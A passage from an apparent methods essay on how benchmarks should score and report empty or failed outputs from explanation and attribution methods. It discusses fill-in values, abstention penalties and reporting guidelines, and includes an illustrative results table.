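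Cao and colleagues also found that a reliability check can reward outputs that contain no recognisable answer. They tested 46 combinations of model, task and prompt format, and in ten of them the model's score stayed the same under five reasonable rules for extracting its answer from the text. In four of those ten, fewer than 5% of the outputs contained a recognisable answer, so there was almost nothing for the rules to extract differently. All-zero attribution maps get perfect stability scores for the same reason. Results tables should therefore report coverage beside every metric, including the secondary ones.

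Code that reports undefined values can still miss some empty results. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) evaluates attribution maps for models that classify heart recordings. It adds up the importance assigned to medically relevant parts of the signal over all heartbeats, then divides by the total importance. An all-zero map for one heartbeat would add 0 to both sums, so the ratio would stay defined and that heartbeat would drop out of the score without a warning. The code has to count all-zero maps before summing.

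### What to fill in for an empty result

Scoring a method 0 when it returns nothing is right only if 0 on that metric means "no better than no explanation". Zero has this meaning for the faithfulness of a single circuit, but not for many other metrics.

| Metric | Better if | What a fill-in of 0 would mean | Fairer fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of one circuit | higher | same as an empty circuit | 0 |
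| CPR | higher | worse than an empty circuit | 0.25 |
| CMD | lower | perfect | 0.749 |
| Deletion | lower | perfect | average over random pixel orders |
| Share of importance on the object | higher | worse than chance | the object's share of the image |
| Max-Sensitivity | lower | perfect | score of a random map |

*When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) tested ways of fitting a prediction model to data with missing values. Several methods failed to run on a health dataset, so the study replaced their output with a constant prediction. A constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, but a miscalibration error of 0.0, the best possible score. Ranking the methods by calibration would therefore put the failed ones at the top.

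The same problem can occur within a pair of metrics that authors usually report together. *Less is More* (2025) evaluates attribution maps with both Deletion and Insertion. Scoring a missing map as 0 on both metrics would give it the best possible Deletion score and the worst possible Insertion score.

Rescaling a metric can make 0 a fair value. *Beyond Local Inspection* points out that a random map already puts some of its importance in the right place, and that the amount depends on how much of the heartbeat the relevant region covers. It therefore rescales its scores so that 0% means chance, 100% means perfect, and a negative score means that the map avoids the region. On a linear scale of this kind,

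$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

If the region covers 30% of the heartbeat, a map that places 65% of its importance there gets a rescaled score of (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.5. If a blank map is given a raw score of 0, its rescaled score is −0.43, the same as a map that places all its importance outside the region. Assigning the 0 after rescaling instead treats the blank map as a random guess.

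When a method returns nothing, a benchmark can fill in the score of either an empty explanation or a random one. The two scores are often close, as they are for CMD. Where they differ, the random explanation's score is usually the safer choice. Filling in the empty explanation's score would reward returning nothing on Max-Sensitivity, and would reward returning noise on metrics where noise scores higher than an empty explanation.

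A developer may also find an explanation that contains no information about the model but scores better than random numbers, such as a map that always highlights the middle of the picture. The best fill-in is then the score of the strongest trivial explanation the benchmark's designers can think of. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for automated machine-learning systems, does something similar by giving failed runs the score of a constant predictor, which ignores the input.

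Some benchmarks replace a method's missing scores with its own average when few are missing and with a lower score when many are. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares four fill-in rules, one of which switches to the score of random predictions when more than 20% of a method's runs fail. Suppose a method averages 0.80 on the runs that succeed and random predictions score 0.50. At a failure rate of 20%, its overall score is still 0.80, but at 21% it drops to 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.50 = 0.74. A developer could therefore skip the worst fifth of the cases without penalty. The study also tests a rule that lowers the fill-in score gradually as failures increase. This avoids the sudden drop but still penalizes the first few failures very little.

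In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to filling in any value. They argue that a failed method usually has no hidden result for that value to estimate. They write that "failure is the result we get!", though they make an exception for timeouts.

The score a benchmark fills in for an empty result can represent how much that result is worth to the people who will use the ranking, even though it isn't an estimate. Benchmark designers need to justify the score, but it doesn't have to match a hidden true value.

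Wünsch and colleagues prefer to score a pipeline with a fallback, "use method A, and if it fails, use method B", because that is what a real user would do. An explanation benchmark could run Anchors for up to ten minutes and, if it times out, mask the features one at a time instead, so that every case has a real explanation with a real score.

The drawback is that the score no longer measures method A alone. In the reanalysis by Pawel and colleagues, one method failed in 77% of the runs in a particular setting. Its false-alarm rate was about 6% on the runs where it worked, but about 2% when a fallback replaced the failed runs, because most of the results then came from the fallback. A pipeline score helps someone choose what to install, but it is little help in judging method A's own explanations.

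### Failure, separate category or honest answer?

Researchers disagree about how heavily to penalize an empty result, largely because they have different users in mind. One genetics study shows how much the penalty matters. *An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) evaluates Open Targets, a public resource that predicts which gene in a stretch of DNA is responsible for a trait. Open Targets made a prediction for 219 of the 296 stretches in the test.

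| Cases counted | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those where it scored every candidate gene | 102 | 0.735 |
| Those where it made any prediction | 219 | 0.493 |
| All, with no prediction counted as a failure | 296 | 0.365 |

The study reports the answered-only and all-case figures together. According to the study, the answered-only figure inflates the score of a method that may decline to answer, while the all-case figure penalizes abstention even where abstaining may be correct.

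Counting empty results as failures suits a user who has to act on every case. An auditor who must sign off on 296 lending decisions can't leave out the 77 that the tool didn't explain. *SpatialBench* counts crashes as failures and calls this conservative. *AMLB* adds that failures aren't random, since they depend on dataset size and balance. But this convention penalizes a correct empty result as much as a crash.

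By contrast, a researcher who wants to build on individual findings, perhaps by spending six months following up one circuit, needs the circuits a method returns to be right and doesn't mind if the method returns nothing for most prompts. A rule that scores an abstention above a wrong answer, such as penalty scoring, suits this user. The version in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where τ is the confidence threshold.

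With τ = 0.5, Open Targets' 108 right and 111 wrong predictions give a utility of (54 − 55.5)/296 = −0.005, slightly worse than returning no predictions. If it had answered only the 102 cases where it scored every candidate, it would have had 75 right and 27 wrong, for a utility of 0.08. Its other 117 predictions were right 28% of the time. They are still useful to someone who must choose a gene anyway, but would distract a user who needs better than even odds.

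Rewarding abstention assumes that the method abstained on purpose. The genetics study cautions that a missing record isn't evidence of good judgement, because the database may lack the data. A benchmark that credits abstentions should require the method to signal explicitly that it is abstaining, and should give no credit for timeouts or crashes.

Reporting empty results separately suits readers who don't yet know which kind of user they are, including most leaderboard readers. *APTInvestBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that investigate cyberattacks, does this for undefined ratios, showing them as "N/A" and leaving them out of per-case averages. But it gives an empty report zero coverage whenever there was something to report. This is sensible because it penalizes agents for returning nothing without also penalizing them for cases that offered nothing to measure. However, separate reporting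 lets authors quote whichever number looks best in their abstracts.

The all-case mean is the best default for the headline score because skipping cases doesn't usually raise it. Reporting coverage and the answered-only mean beside it lets researchers who value trustworthy individual findings use those two numbers instead.

### What recent guidelines ask for

Pawel and colleagues reviewed 482 simulation studies in statistics journals and found that only 23% mentioned missing results, 19% gave their frequency and 14% explained how they had handled them. They recommend reporting the number of failures for each method and condition, even when it is zero, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were no failures or nobody checked for them.

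Wünsch and colleagues offer a short version for researchers with little time. It consists of the results with failed cases dropped for the failing method only, the results with them dropped for every method, and the share of failures. In their example, the choice between the two ways of dropping cases changed the ranking when just over 1% of the datasets caused failures. At higher failure rates, it moved methods by up to three places in a ranking of five. But the short version leaves out the all-case mean, which a reader who has to act on every case needs.

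*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) similarly advises publishing results under several ways of handling missing values. In *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict hand movements, a report may either score missing results as zero or compare models on shared cases, but it must state its policy, which cases it includes and how many there are. When the software fills in a zero, it also keeps the original status and the reason, so readers can undo the choice later.

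Guidance for explanation methods is less developed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, organised around assumptions such as the baseline input and how a method removes features. The checklist has no item for the number of empty maps or undefined scores.

### A model results table

The next table applies the conventions to two invented methods on 200 ordinary cases and 100 null cases. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random explanations average 0.10.

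| | Method A | Method B | Always empty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All-case mean (empty = 0.10)** | **0.58** | **0.60** | **0.10** | **0.10** |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answered-only mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | undefined | 0.10 |
| Mean on the 160 cases that A and B both answered | 0.70 | 0.68 | none | 0.10 |
| Worst-case to best-case mean | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
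| Timeouts and crashes | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank outputs | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Explanations with an undefined score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null cases correctly left empty | 85 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Method B's headline score is 0.02 higher, and an auditor who needs an explanation for every case would start with it. But B also returns a false explanation for 90 of the 100 null cases, so its explanations need checking wherever there may be nothing to find. Method A scores slightly better on the shared cases and much better on the null ones, which makes it the natural choice for a researcher. A would also have had the higher headline score if it had returned explanations for its 40 empty cases and averaged more than 0.20 on them.

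If the methods provide confidence scores, a risk-coverage curve can go in a figure beside the table. The statement below covers method A, and an author could copy it and change the numbers.

> Before running any explanation method, we removed 6 cases on which the metric is undefined for every method, then fixed the list of 200 ordinary cases and 100 null cases. Method A returned an explanation for 160 of the 200 ordinary cases (80%). It abstained on 30, timed out on 8 and returned a blank output on 2. The metric was defined for every explanation it returned. Our main score is the mean over all 200 ordinary cases, with each empty result scored 0.10, the average score of a random explanation. Method A's main score is 0.58. Its mean over the 160 answered cases is 0.70. Depending on how the other 40 are scored, its mean over all 200 lies between 0.56 and 0.76. It correctly returned nothing on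 85 of the 100 null cases. We did not change the cases, exclusions or fill-in value after seeing any scores.

An abstract or figure caption can use a shorter form, such as "0.58 over all 200 cases (empty = 0.10); 0.70 on the 80% answered; 85% of null cases correctly left empty."
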